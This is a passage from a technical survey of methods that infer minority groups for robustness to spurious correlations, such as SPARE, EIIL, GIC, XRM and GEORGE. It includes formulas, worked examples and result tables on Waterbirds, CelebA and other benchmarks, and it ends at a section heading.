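SPARE begins with a short run of standard training, which lasted two epochs on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds and one on CelebA. It then clusters the examples within each class by the model's outputs, usually with k-means. K-means places $k$ centres among the outputs, then alternates between assigning each example to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its examples, until the clusters stop changing.

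Suppose a class contains eight landbirds, and a positive output means "landbird". The three birds on water have outputs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the five on land have outputs of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The network classifies all eight correctly, so the error set is empty. K-means with $k = 2$ still puts the three birds on water in one cluster and the five on land in the other.

SPARE chooses the number of clusters by their *silhouette score*. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

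$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

A value near 1 means the example lies well inside its own cluster, and a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters. For the bird with an output of 0.5, $a_i = 0.2$ and $b_i = 2.5$, which gives 0.92. The average over all eight birds is 0.86. With three clusters, k-means splits the birds on land into two sets and the average drops to 0.62, so SPARE would use two clusters.

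The second stage of training draws examples with unequal probabilities. If example $i$ belongs to a cluster with $m_i$ members, its probability within its class is

$$p_i = \frac{(1/m_i)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j (1/m_j)^{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, each cluster makes up the same share of the draws from its class. With a higher $\lambda$, smaller clusters make up a larger share than bigger ones. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 if a class's silhouette score is at least 0.9, and to 2 or 3 otherwise. The invented class has a score of 0.86, so $\lambda$ would be 2 or 3. With $\lambda = 2$, the three birds on water would make up 62.5% of the draws.

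The effect can be much larger on real data. In Colored MNIST, only about 50 of the roughly 10,000 training images in each class have one of the four minority colours. If SPARE finds a cluster for each colour, it draws each minority image about 800 times as often as a majority image.

On Waterbirds, both classes scored below 0.9, and Yang and colleagues used $\lambda = 3$. If the clusters had matched the true groups, SPARE would have drawn about 360 landbirds on water for every landbird on land, reversing the spurious correlation. The actual clusters were therefore probably much closer in size than the true groups, with many majority images in the smaller cluster.

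### Better groups or better retraining?

The table shows worst-group test accuracies as Yang and colleagues list them. The SPARE results are averages over three runs. Some of the other results come from earlier papers, so training settings may differ between rows. EIIL and PGI search for a split of the data. "Group balancing" samples equally from the true groups.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
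|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| EIIL | 72.8% | 83.5% | 81.7% |
| PGI | 73.5% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Group balancing, true groups | 82.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

SPARE has the highest score on all three datasets, even compared with methods that are given the true groups. More accurate groups can't fully explain this result, because inferred groups can't be more accurate than the true ones.

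Yang and colleagues measured the effects of the groups and the retraining method separately on Waterbirds by keeping SPARE's groups and changing only the retraining method. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups, compared with 83.5% with EIIL's groups and 89.9% with the true ones. SPARE's own sampling reached 91.6%. About half of SPARE's 8-point lead over EIIL therefore comes from the groups and half from the retraining. Of its lead over Just Train Twice, about 3 points come from the groups and 5 from the retraining.

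CelebA provides more direct evidence about the groups. Yang and colleagues compared the inferred groups with each photograph's annotated attributes using Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. The groups from Just Train Twice and EIIL corresponded most closely to blond hair, which is the class label, and SPARE's to gender. This fits the large share of blond women in Just Train Twice's error set.

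SPARE also takes little extra time to run, because it changes how often it samples each image instead of adding copies to the training set. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for standard training and just over 9 hours for Just Train Twice.

### When clusters mislead

SPARE assumes that the spurious feature causes the largest early differences in output within a class, but other properties of an image can also cause such differences. For example, if some photographs in a class are sharp and others blurred, the clusters may reflect sharpness, and SPARE would then give extra weight to the rarer kind.

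It also divides every class, even those without a spurious feature, because a silhouette needs at least two clusters. Data without real groups can still score fairly high. Outputs spread evenly along a line, for example, have an average silhouette of about 0.63 when cut in half. The scores on Colored MNIST (0.978 to 0.997) are far above this, but those on Waterbirds (0.886 and 0.758) are closer to it and therefore less conclusive.

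The outputs may also contain too little information. With two classes, only the difference between the two outputs affects the prediction, so clustering effectively uses a single number per image. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues got better results by clustering the activations that feed into the network's last layer instead. They suspect that CelebA is complex enough for the extra dimensions to help.

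### Searching for an unstable correlation

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a different idea. *Invariant learning* trains a model on data that come in several parts, called environments, such as X-rays from different hospitals. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every part. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's internal description of an input, the condition for two parts is

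$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Someone normally has to supply the parts, but Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, infers them. It keeps a trained reference model fixed and searches for the division of the data that most strongly violates the condition. It then trains a new model on the two parts with an invariant learning method or group DRO.

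To measure the violation, EIIL multiplies the reference model's outputs $f(x_i)$ by a number $w$ and asks how the loss would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If the best value of $w$ differs between the parts, so does the best classifier. Each example gets an adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to part $e$, and the search maximises

$$\sum_{e}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i), y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

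In an example with two equally large classes, 95% of the images have the background that matches their class, and the reference model has learned only the background. Its logistic loss is lowest when it is 95% confident, which corresponds to an output of about 2.94 or −2.94, depending on the background. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is then −0.15 for an image with a matching background and +2.80 for a mismatched one, where a negative value means that larger outputs would lower the loss and a positive value means that they would raise it. These derivatives average to zero over the whole dataset and to nearly zero in a random half. The objective reaches its maximum when one part contains all the matching images and the other all the mismatched ones, because the derivatives within each part then all have the same sign.

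Creager and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reference model depends only on the spurious feature, the condition fails most strongly when one part contains the examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label and the other contains the rest. The images with water backgrounds are then divided into waterbirds in one part and landbirds in the other. So the split tends to follow the spurious feature, even though nobody has specified what that feature is.

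The formula also reveals a drawback when there are two classes and the loss is logistic. The derivative for an example is then positive exactly when the reference model misclassifies it, so the best possible split puts all the errors in one part and all the correct answers in the other. The part with the errors is the error set of Just Train Twice, which finds it by a simpler method. The eight landbirds in the earlier example would all end up in the same part.

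Creager and colleagues observed the same behaviour on CivilComments, where a faster version of the search consistently separated errors from correct answers and the full search gave no better results. A search that stops before reaching the maximum could produce a different split, but the objective does not favour separating minority examples that the model classifies correctly.

### Dependence on the reference model

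On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues split the data using a reference model trained for one epoch, then applied group DRO to the resulting groups. Most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land were placed in the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. The method worked less well when the reference model was trained for longer, which they attribute to the network relying on the background early in training.

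To test this dependence, they used a two-class version of Colored MNIST (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 85% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. Test accuracy was 13.8% for standard training and 68.4% for EIIL, close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach. Invariant learning on the dataset's original two environments reached 65.5%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one of those environments and 90% in the other, a much weaker contrast than EIIL searches for. However, the gap between 65.5% and 68.4% is no larger than the variation between runs.

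Creager and colleagues then varied the share of flipped labels. When it was below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, and standard training did well, but EIIL failed. The reference model relied on shape, so its errors were mostly digits with flipped labels. EIIL therefore split the data into one group where shape agrees with the label and another where it disagrees, which made shape, the core feature, look unstable. When they replaced the reference model with a classifier that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

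EIIL thus assumes that the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature. If it doesn't, wrong labels can mislead EIIL. The choice of reference model can also change what the method does. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data, and the selected model predicted the same label for every comment. Splitting the comments by its errors therefore separates toxic from non-toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that balancing the two labels is enough to do well on this dataset.

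A test on census records shows how much the split contributes by itself. The task was to predict income, and Creager and colleagues altered the data so that race and sex predicted it in opposite directions in training and testing. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 79.8%. Accuracy was 69.2% when the two inferred parts counted equally in the loss without the invariance penalty, and 17.6% with the penalty but a random split.

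### A penalty on average predictions

Predictive group invariance, or PGI, is a variant that changes the retraining. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, take the two parts from EIIL's search and add a penalty if the new model's average prediction for a class differs between them. As *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) writes it, the penalty for class $c$ is

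$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_{\text{hard}}^{\,c}\,\|\,\bar p_{\text{easy}}^{\,c}\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted distribution over the labels in each part. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the model gives waterbirds an average probability of 95% for the correct label in the easy part and 50% in the hard part. The penalty is then 0.83, and it disappears once the two averages are equal.

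On synthetic datasets, Ahmed and colleagues improved on standard training even without validation data in which the correlation had shifted. Like EIIL, PGI depends on the reference model, because it uses the same split. Its penalty compares only the averages of the two parts, so it can be small even when the model makes very different predictions for individual images.

### Two parts may not be enough

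Even a perfect split into majority and minority can leave a spurious feature undetected. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) considers data with two spurious features of unequal strength. Suppose a digit's colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images and a patch in the corner agrees in 80%, independently of each other within each class. A reference model that uses both will follow the colour whenever they conflict, so its errors are the images with a misleading colour. The patch still agrees with the label 80% of the time in both parts of the resulting split, so it looks as stable as a core feature, and the split does not discourage the new model from using it.

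Chen and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from MNIST. When they chose settings on data resembling the training set, test accuracy was 50.6% for both standard training and EIIL with one common penalty, and 50.7% when the same penalty was applied using the true majority and minority groups. A classifier using only the shape would reach about 75%.

Their own method, SCILL, can divide the data by the reference model's output into more than two parts. It keeps dividing a part until the output no longer predicts the label within it. SCILL raised accuracy to 62.5%. When they instead chose settings on the test distribution, EIIL reached 63.6% and SCILL 67.5%.

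A second problem arises if the labels are unevenly distributed between the parts. Suppose one part contains mostly landbirds and the other mostly waterbirds. A blurred bird that could be either is then more likely to be a landbird in the first part, so even a model that uses only the bird violates the invariance condition. In the split that Chen and colleagues obtained from EIIL on MultiNLI, the ratio of examples with the first label to examples with the second was 2.87 in one part and 0.17 in the other.

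The usual benchmarks differ in whether the majority and minority images have the same class balance. On Waterbirds they do, with landbirds making up 77% of each. An error set can still be far from balanced, since about 72% of the images flagged by Just Train Twice are waterbirds. On CelebA, even a perfect split is unbalanced, because 25% of the majority images show blond hair but only 2% of the minority images do. Such imbalance affects penalties that enforce the invariance condition directly. PGI avoids the problem by comparing predictions within each class.

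### Comparing two datasets

SPARE and EIIL assume that what a network learns first is spurious. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces GIC (group inference via data comparison), which replaces part of this assumption with information from a second dataset, the comparison data, in which the groups occur in different proportions. A core feature should have the same relation to the label in both datasets, while a spurious feature's relation to the label should change.

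GIC trains a small classifier on the internal features of an existing network. Its output $\hat a$ is a guess at the spurious feature's value, and training minimises

$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the label and the guess on the training data, and it favours features that predict the label. The second term favours features whose relation to the label differs between the datasets, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. An example's inferred group is its label together with $\hat a$. If the comparison data have no labels, GIC compares the distribution of the network's internal features instead.

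In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 85% of the birds on water and 1.6% of those on land are waterbirds. In the validation set, which Han and Zou use as comparison data, the figure is 22% for both backgrounds. The divergence would be about 0.37 if $\hat a$ followed the background and zero if it followed the type of bird.

The difference exists only because the makers of Waterbirds used the group annotations to balance the validation set. After a random split, the second term would have almost nothing to detect. CelebA comes close to this case. Among women, 24.2% are blond in the training set and 25.2% in the validation set, compared with 2.0% and 2.2% among men. GIC still did well on CelebA, but when Han and Zou changed the proportions in the comparison data, worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the difference, and results varied more between runs when there was almost no difference.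 Han and Zou suggest that GIC then tends to learn the spurious feature first, which is the assumption behind the other methods.

If no suitable dataset exists, Han and Zou propose making one by sampling equally from the errors and the correct answers of a standard model. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.3% for the labelled validation set. But they first mixed the training and validation data, so the result still benefits from the balanced validation images. The sampling also makes the method depend on a model's errors again.

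Like Yang and colleagues, Han and Zou compared groups and retraining methods separately. Their table gives worst-group accuracies for groups from a standard model, from EIIL's search and from GIC with labelled comparison data. The retraining methods include subsampling, which shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water.

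| Retraining method | Waterbirds: standard model | Waterbirds: EIIL | Waterbirds: GIC | CelebA: standard model | CelebA: EIIL | CelebA: GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upweighting | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

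GIC's groups gave the best result in every comparison, though sometimes by less than a point. On Waterbirds, accuracy depended more on the retraining method than on the groups. Changing the retraining method while keeping GIC's groups changed accuracy by up to 6.1 points, while changing the groups but keeping the same retraining method changed it by at most 4.6 points.

These results also depend on group annotations, which Han and Zou used to decide when to stop training the final model. Without early stopping, Mixup with GIC's groups reached 80.1% on Waterbirds instead of 86.3%.

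Any difference between the two datasets can cause errors in GIC if it changes how well a feature predicts the label. For instance, if the comparison photographs were blurrier, the shape of a bird's bill would predict its type less reliably in them, and GIC could misclassify this core feature as spurious.

The inferred groups also follow visible features more closely than they follow the annotators' categories. Of the CelebA images for which GIC got the gender wrong, 91.7% showed women, typically with short hair, and the rest showed men with long hair. On Waterbirds, most of the mistakes were water backgrounds with many trees or other greenery, which GIC classified as land. Han and Zou argue that such mistakes can help Mixup, because blending a long-haired blond woman with a short-haired one weakens the link between blond hair and long hair. The same mistakes harm methods that resample the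 groups, because blond women far outnumber blond men. Even if GIC misclassifies only a small share of the women, they can make up much of the inferred group of blond men and receive the extra weight meant for the men.

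## What remains visible after the model has converged

Most methods for finding minority examples measure a network before it has fitted them, because its training errors on them disappear afterwards. The network still makes errors on new minority images, as it did in the 2019 Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, so it must fit the minority training images in a way that doesn't generalize to new ones. A measurement sensitive to how a network fits an image could therefore work at the end of training, without anyone having to find the right moment to stop.

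### Why the gap vanishes on the training data

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compared models of different sizes, using the true group annotations to give every group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% on the training images and 74.4% on the test images, while the largest networks reached 100% in training and less than 40% in testing. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group accuracy of 82.3% in training and 73.4% in testing, while models large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6% in testing. Small models also did badly on the worst group when the groups were not reweighted, so size is not the only cause.

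A large network can reach zero training error by using the background and memorising the images where the background misleads, or by using the bird and memorising the images where the bird is hard to recognise. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever option leaves fewer images to memorise. On Waterbirds, using the background leaves 240. If one bird in ten were too blurred or obscured to recognise, using the bird would leave about 480, so training would favour the background.

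They make this precise for a linear model whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of different examples hardly overlap, so the model can use an example's noise to correct its output on that example without changing the others. Among all the weight vectors $w$ that fit the training data with a fixed margin, logistic regression tends towards the direction of the shortest. For a model that ignores the core feature, and for one that ignores the spurious feature, the squared lengths satisfy

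$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ the number of all examples, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise vectors and the $\gamma$s are constants. (The first bound holds for the best such model, the second for all of them.) The first grows with the minority and the second with the whole dataset, so the spurious solution is shorter if the minority is small enough. For majorities of at least 99.95% and a spurious feature with very little noise, they prove that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong on new data.

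Removing majority images helps here, but reweighting the groups doesn't, because the shortest solution depends on which examples the model has to fit and not on their weights. Cutting Waterbirds to 56 images per group leaves 224. The background would mislead on 112 of them, while the bird would be unrecognisable in only about 22. On CelebA, a large network trained on such a subsample (3.4% of the data) reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, well above the small network trained on all the data.

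*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) uses a simplified setting to analyse how a model fits the minority examples after it has learned the spurious feature. If the inputs contain nothing specific to individual examples, the model has to shift its decision boundary towards the core feature, and it generalises well. If they do contain such details, the model can use them to fit the minority examples without moving the boundary. This explains why the gap eventually closes in theories that assume every example is new, but can persist on a fixed training set.

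### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study shows how large the difference can be when data are scarce. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on sets of 800 images, with only 8 in each minority group. In one version of each dataset, 98% of the images in each class had the spurious feature value typical of that class. In the other version, only one class had such a majority and the other was evenly split. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training images, then on the test images.

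| Task | Spurious feature | Correlation in both classes | Correlation in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% → 1.8% | 100% → 12.0% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Opacity of a watermark | 12.5% → 7.3% | 100% → 1.0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 100% → 38.2% | 100% → 40.6% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 100% → 9.2% | 100% → 42.1% |

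In seven of these eight cases, the training data showed no gap. In the eighth, the network had fitted only one of the eight images in its worst group. Delzer and Bender kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy, which in that case probably came before memorisation. On a ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, the smallest group had 93 training images, and worst-group accuracy was about the same on training and test data (49.4% and 48.1%). Memorisation, rather than the end of training, thus makes the training gap vanish.

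Held-out data can also hide the gap if they contain few minority examples. The validation sets for the eight artificial cases had two images per minority group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For the tissue samples with a correlation in both classes, average accuracy over the four groups was 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

Memorisation also weakens group DRO, since a group that the network has memorised no longer has a high training loss. Even with the true groups and a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% on the first smiling task, lower than the original network's 7.3%. But on the first task with squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%.

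### Mistakes on the other half of the data

A network can't memorise images it never trains on. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), which uses this fact by splitting the training set at random into two halves and training one network on each. Each network's mistakes on the half it hasn't seen remain when the other network memorises those images.

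Splitting the data isn't enough by itself. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a standard network on Waterbirds gets about 62% of its worst group right on new data, so its mistakes would reveal well under half of that group. They deliberately make both networks worse. At every step:

1. Each network predicts the labels of the half it doesn't train on.
2. Each image's label changes to that prediction with a probability that depends on the network's confidence $p$. With $C$ classes, the probability is $\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$.
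3. Each network takes a training step on its own half with the current labels, giving the classes equal weight.

Suppose the second network has never trained on a certain image of a waterbird on land and is 95% confident that it shows a landbird. With two classes, the label changes to "landbird" with probability $(0.95-0.5)\times 2 = 0.9$. The first network, which trains on this image, then learns to classify it as a landbird too. It therefore relies more on the background and makes more confident mistakes on the second network's half. At the start of training, confidence is close to 50%, so hardly any labels change. If the prediction agrees with the label, the change has no effect.

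When training ends, XRM flags every image for which at least one network's prediction differs from the original label. On Waterbirds, almost all the label changes were in the two minority groups, and the changes levelled off during training, so XRM needs no early stopping. Both the split and the label changes turned out to be essential.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy for group DRO with three sources of groups, averaged over ten runs by Pezeshki and colleagues.

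| Dataset | Class labels only | XRM groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |

XRM's groups are less accurate than they appear from these figures. With subsampling instead of group DRO, they gave 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% for the true groups.

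XRM also assumes, like the early methods, that the feature a network learns most easily is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on versions of Colored MNIST. On two versions in which colour was the core feature and shape the spurious one, standard training reached 75% and 85%, while XRM followed by group DRO reached 40% and 57%. The pooled training data for these versions were indistinguishable from those of two others, in which shape was the core feature and XRM did much better than standard training.

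### Clusters in the internal features

A network can keep a representation of the spurious feature after the gap has closed. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in that representation. GEORGE trains a standard model, records the activations that feed into the last layer, and compresses them to a few dimensions. It then clusters the examples within each class and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. Because ordinary clustering tended to miss small groups, GEORGE also splits clusters further and keeps the new ones only if they are well separated. It chooses the number of clusters using a version of the silhouette score.

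Sohoni and colleagues argue that two groups with different accuracies must have differently distributed activations, because the prediction depends only on the activations. In Kumar's run, the network classified 93.6% of waterbirds on water correctly and 57.3% of those on land. The region of activation space that the network labels as waterbird therefore contains 93.6% of one group and 57.3% of the other. The larger the accuracy gap, the more the two distributions must differ. The argument applies to any data that show the gap. If the network has memorised its training images, there is no gap on them, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the groups' activations differ on those images, although they may still differ.

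The clusters contained most of the minority images, but also many others. On Waterbirds, every run had one cluster with at least 91% of the waterbirds on land and another with at least 93% of the landbirds on water. Minority images made up as little as 19% of the first cluster and 33% of the second. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA.

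The problem on CelebA was the trained classifier's activations. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of a large pretrained image model instead, the purity of the cluster for blond men rose from 14% to at least 93%, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained features worked less well than the trained classifier's.

The clusters can also give a rough estimate of the worst-group accuracy gap when the groups are unlabelled. On Waterbirds, the standard model had an overall accuracy of 97.3%, a worst-cluster accuracy of 76.8% and a true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%. The gap estimated from the clusters was therefore 20.5 percentage points, about 60% of the true gap of 34 points.

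In a set of skin photographs, some benign lesions appeared with a coloured patch, a spurious feature that made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these from the benign lesions without a patch. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster that nobody had specified in advance, in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The model did worse on such lesions, but they are also harder for doctors, so a cluster with low accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a spurious feature.

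### Fragile predictions

Kumar tests the training images of a converged network directly. The idea is that a network classifies majority images by a rule that many of them share, while it fits each minority image through details of that image. If so, a small disturbance should change its predictions for minority images more often. The method blurs each image with a filter 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image's width, and flags the image if the predicted class changes:

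$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max f(T(x_i)) \ne \arg\max f(x_i), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the network and $T$ the blur. This takes two predictions per image and needs neither a threshold nor group annotations. The flagged and unflagged images of each class form separate groups, and a second network trains on equal numbers of draws from each.

| Group | Flagged | Test accuracy: standard training | Blur-based groups | True groups |
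|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Rebalancing with the 462 flagged images, 169 of them from the minority groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This closed 82% of the gap to the 85.8% that the same procedure achieved with true group labels. Landbirds on water improved much less than waterbirds on land, even though the method found the same share of both. This may be because landbirds on land are so numerous that wrongly flagging 7.3% of them adds about 255 to a group with only 130 landbirds on water. After rebalancing, landbirds on water make up about 18% of the landbirds used to train the second network, while waterbirds on land make up about 26% of the waterbirds.

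Rebalancing also gives the two classes equal weight, which could account for part of the gain, though probably a small part. In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Abhishek Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that balancing the classes alone barely changed worst-group accuracy (72.6% against 72.4%).

It is less clear that the blur detects memorisation. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a bill, but keeps colours and coarse structure, including most of the background. A network that had properly learned to recognise birds might also rely on the background when the picture is blurred. Its predictions would then change mainly for minority images, whether or not it had memorised them. Blurring held-out images that the network classifies correctly would help distinguish the two explanations,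 since the network can't have memorised those. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, blurring could remove it and flag the majority instead.

Experiments that alter the network rather than the image give more direct evidence of memorisation. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that changing the prediction for a minority training example required switching off fewer neurons than for other examples. Switching off the neurons most critical to such an example raised worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases, which would be surprising if those neurons encoded the core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons that strongly affected training accuracy on minority groups but hardly affected it on majority groups.

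Kumar tested the blur on one dataset with one random seed, tried no other blur sizes in this procedure, and did not compare it with other methods under matched conditions. The evidence that the signal weakens at earlier checkpoints is preliminary. The results show that many minority images can still be found using a converged network, but not that the end of training is the best time to look for them.

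### The same groups early and late

The early errors of Just Train Twice and the two late signals find different minority images in Waterbirds. "Found" is the share of the minority group that a method captures, and "purity" is the group's share of the images that the method flags in that group's class. The GEORGE figures are minimums over several runs, and the networks were trained differently.

| Signal | Landbirds on water: found | Purity | Waterbirds on land: found | Purity |
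|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early errors (Just Train Twice) | 37% | 95% | 87.5% | 26% |
| Late clusters (GEORGE) | 93% | 33% | 91% | 19% |
| Late blur test (Kumar) | 71% | 34% | 70% | 51% |

Like the blur test, GEORGE finds far more of the landbirds on water than early errors do, but both late signals produce a much less pure set of landbirds. Among waterbirds, the blur test's set is about twice as pure as the set of early errors.

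A fairer comparison takes one kind of signal and changes only when it is measured. For errors on the training data, measuring early is clearly better. Pezeshki and colleagues report that earlier work that inferred groups from errors reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% on Waterbirds when the first model stopped at exactly the right time, and 68% without early stopping.

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, found the same for a signal that should, in principle, suit a converged network. *Self-influence* estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the network had trained without it:

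$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Researchers use it to find wrong labels, because a network can fit a mislabelled image only by training on that image. On a version of CIFAR10 in which the type of image corruption was the spurious feature, the precision of self-influence in finding minority images fell markedly as training continued. This happened whether the minority made up 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data.

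Jung and colleagues' explanation is that a minority image has a correct label and shares its core feature with the majority, so a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull. Once the network has learned something about seagulls, it depends less on having seen that particular picture. They therefore measure self-influence after five epochs, in a network biased with generalised cross-entropy. They keep only images that rank in the top 100 of their class by self-influence in all three of their networks. On Waterbirds, 64% of the selected images were from the minority, and fine-tuning a standard model on them raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%.

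This is hard to reconcile with Kumar's account. If a converged network fits minority images one by one, its prediction for each should depend heavily on that image being in the training set, and self-influence should identify these images well. Jung and colleagues' networks may have learned more of the core feature late in training than Kumar's did. Alternatively, the blur test may respond to background that survives the blur rather than to memorisation. Measuring both signals at several checkpoints of one training run could decide between these explanations.

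On held-out data, the time of measurement seems to matter much less. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a trained network on up to 500 held-out examples. They chose those with the highest loss under either the converged network or an early checkpoint, saved after 10%, 20% or 50% of training. (EVaLS, another method, also uses the losses of a trained model.) In a third version, they chose the examples on which the converged network and the early checkpoint disagreed most. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

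| Examples selected by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the converged network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Loss of the early checkpoint | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement between the two | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Random choice | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |

On every dataset, the first two rows differ by less than the variation between runs. The comparison is least informative on Waterbirds, where each class in the held-out data is split equally between the two backgrounds, so even a random choice does well. On CivilComments, selecting by loss did much worse than selecting at random.

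Disagreement between two checkpoints can identify the minority even if nobody knows which checkpoint relies more on the spurious feature. Suppose the last layer moves weight $\delta$ from one feature to the other between the checkpoints. The output then changes by $\delta$ times the difference between the two features' values. These values partly cancel in a majority example, where they have the same sign, but their magnitudes add in a minority example, where they have opposite signs. With values of size 1 and 0.8, the size of the change is $0.2\,|\delta|$ on the majority and $1.8\,|\delta|$ on the minority, regardless of the direction of the shift.

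The direction of change varies between datasets. In LaBonte and colleagues' runs on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, the opposite of what methods based on early errors assume.

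## When early signals miss the group

Just Train Twice, SPARE and EIIL all rely on an early checkpoint where the network uses the spurious feature much more than the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the assumption that networks learn spurious features faster "tenuous", even though they prove it for their own XOR model. If the spurious feature is also slow to learn, or if the network learns both features over the same period, no checkpoint separates them cleanly. With several spurious features, a checkpoint that reveals one may not reveal the others.

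### A spurious feature that takes longer to learn

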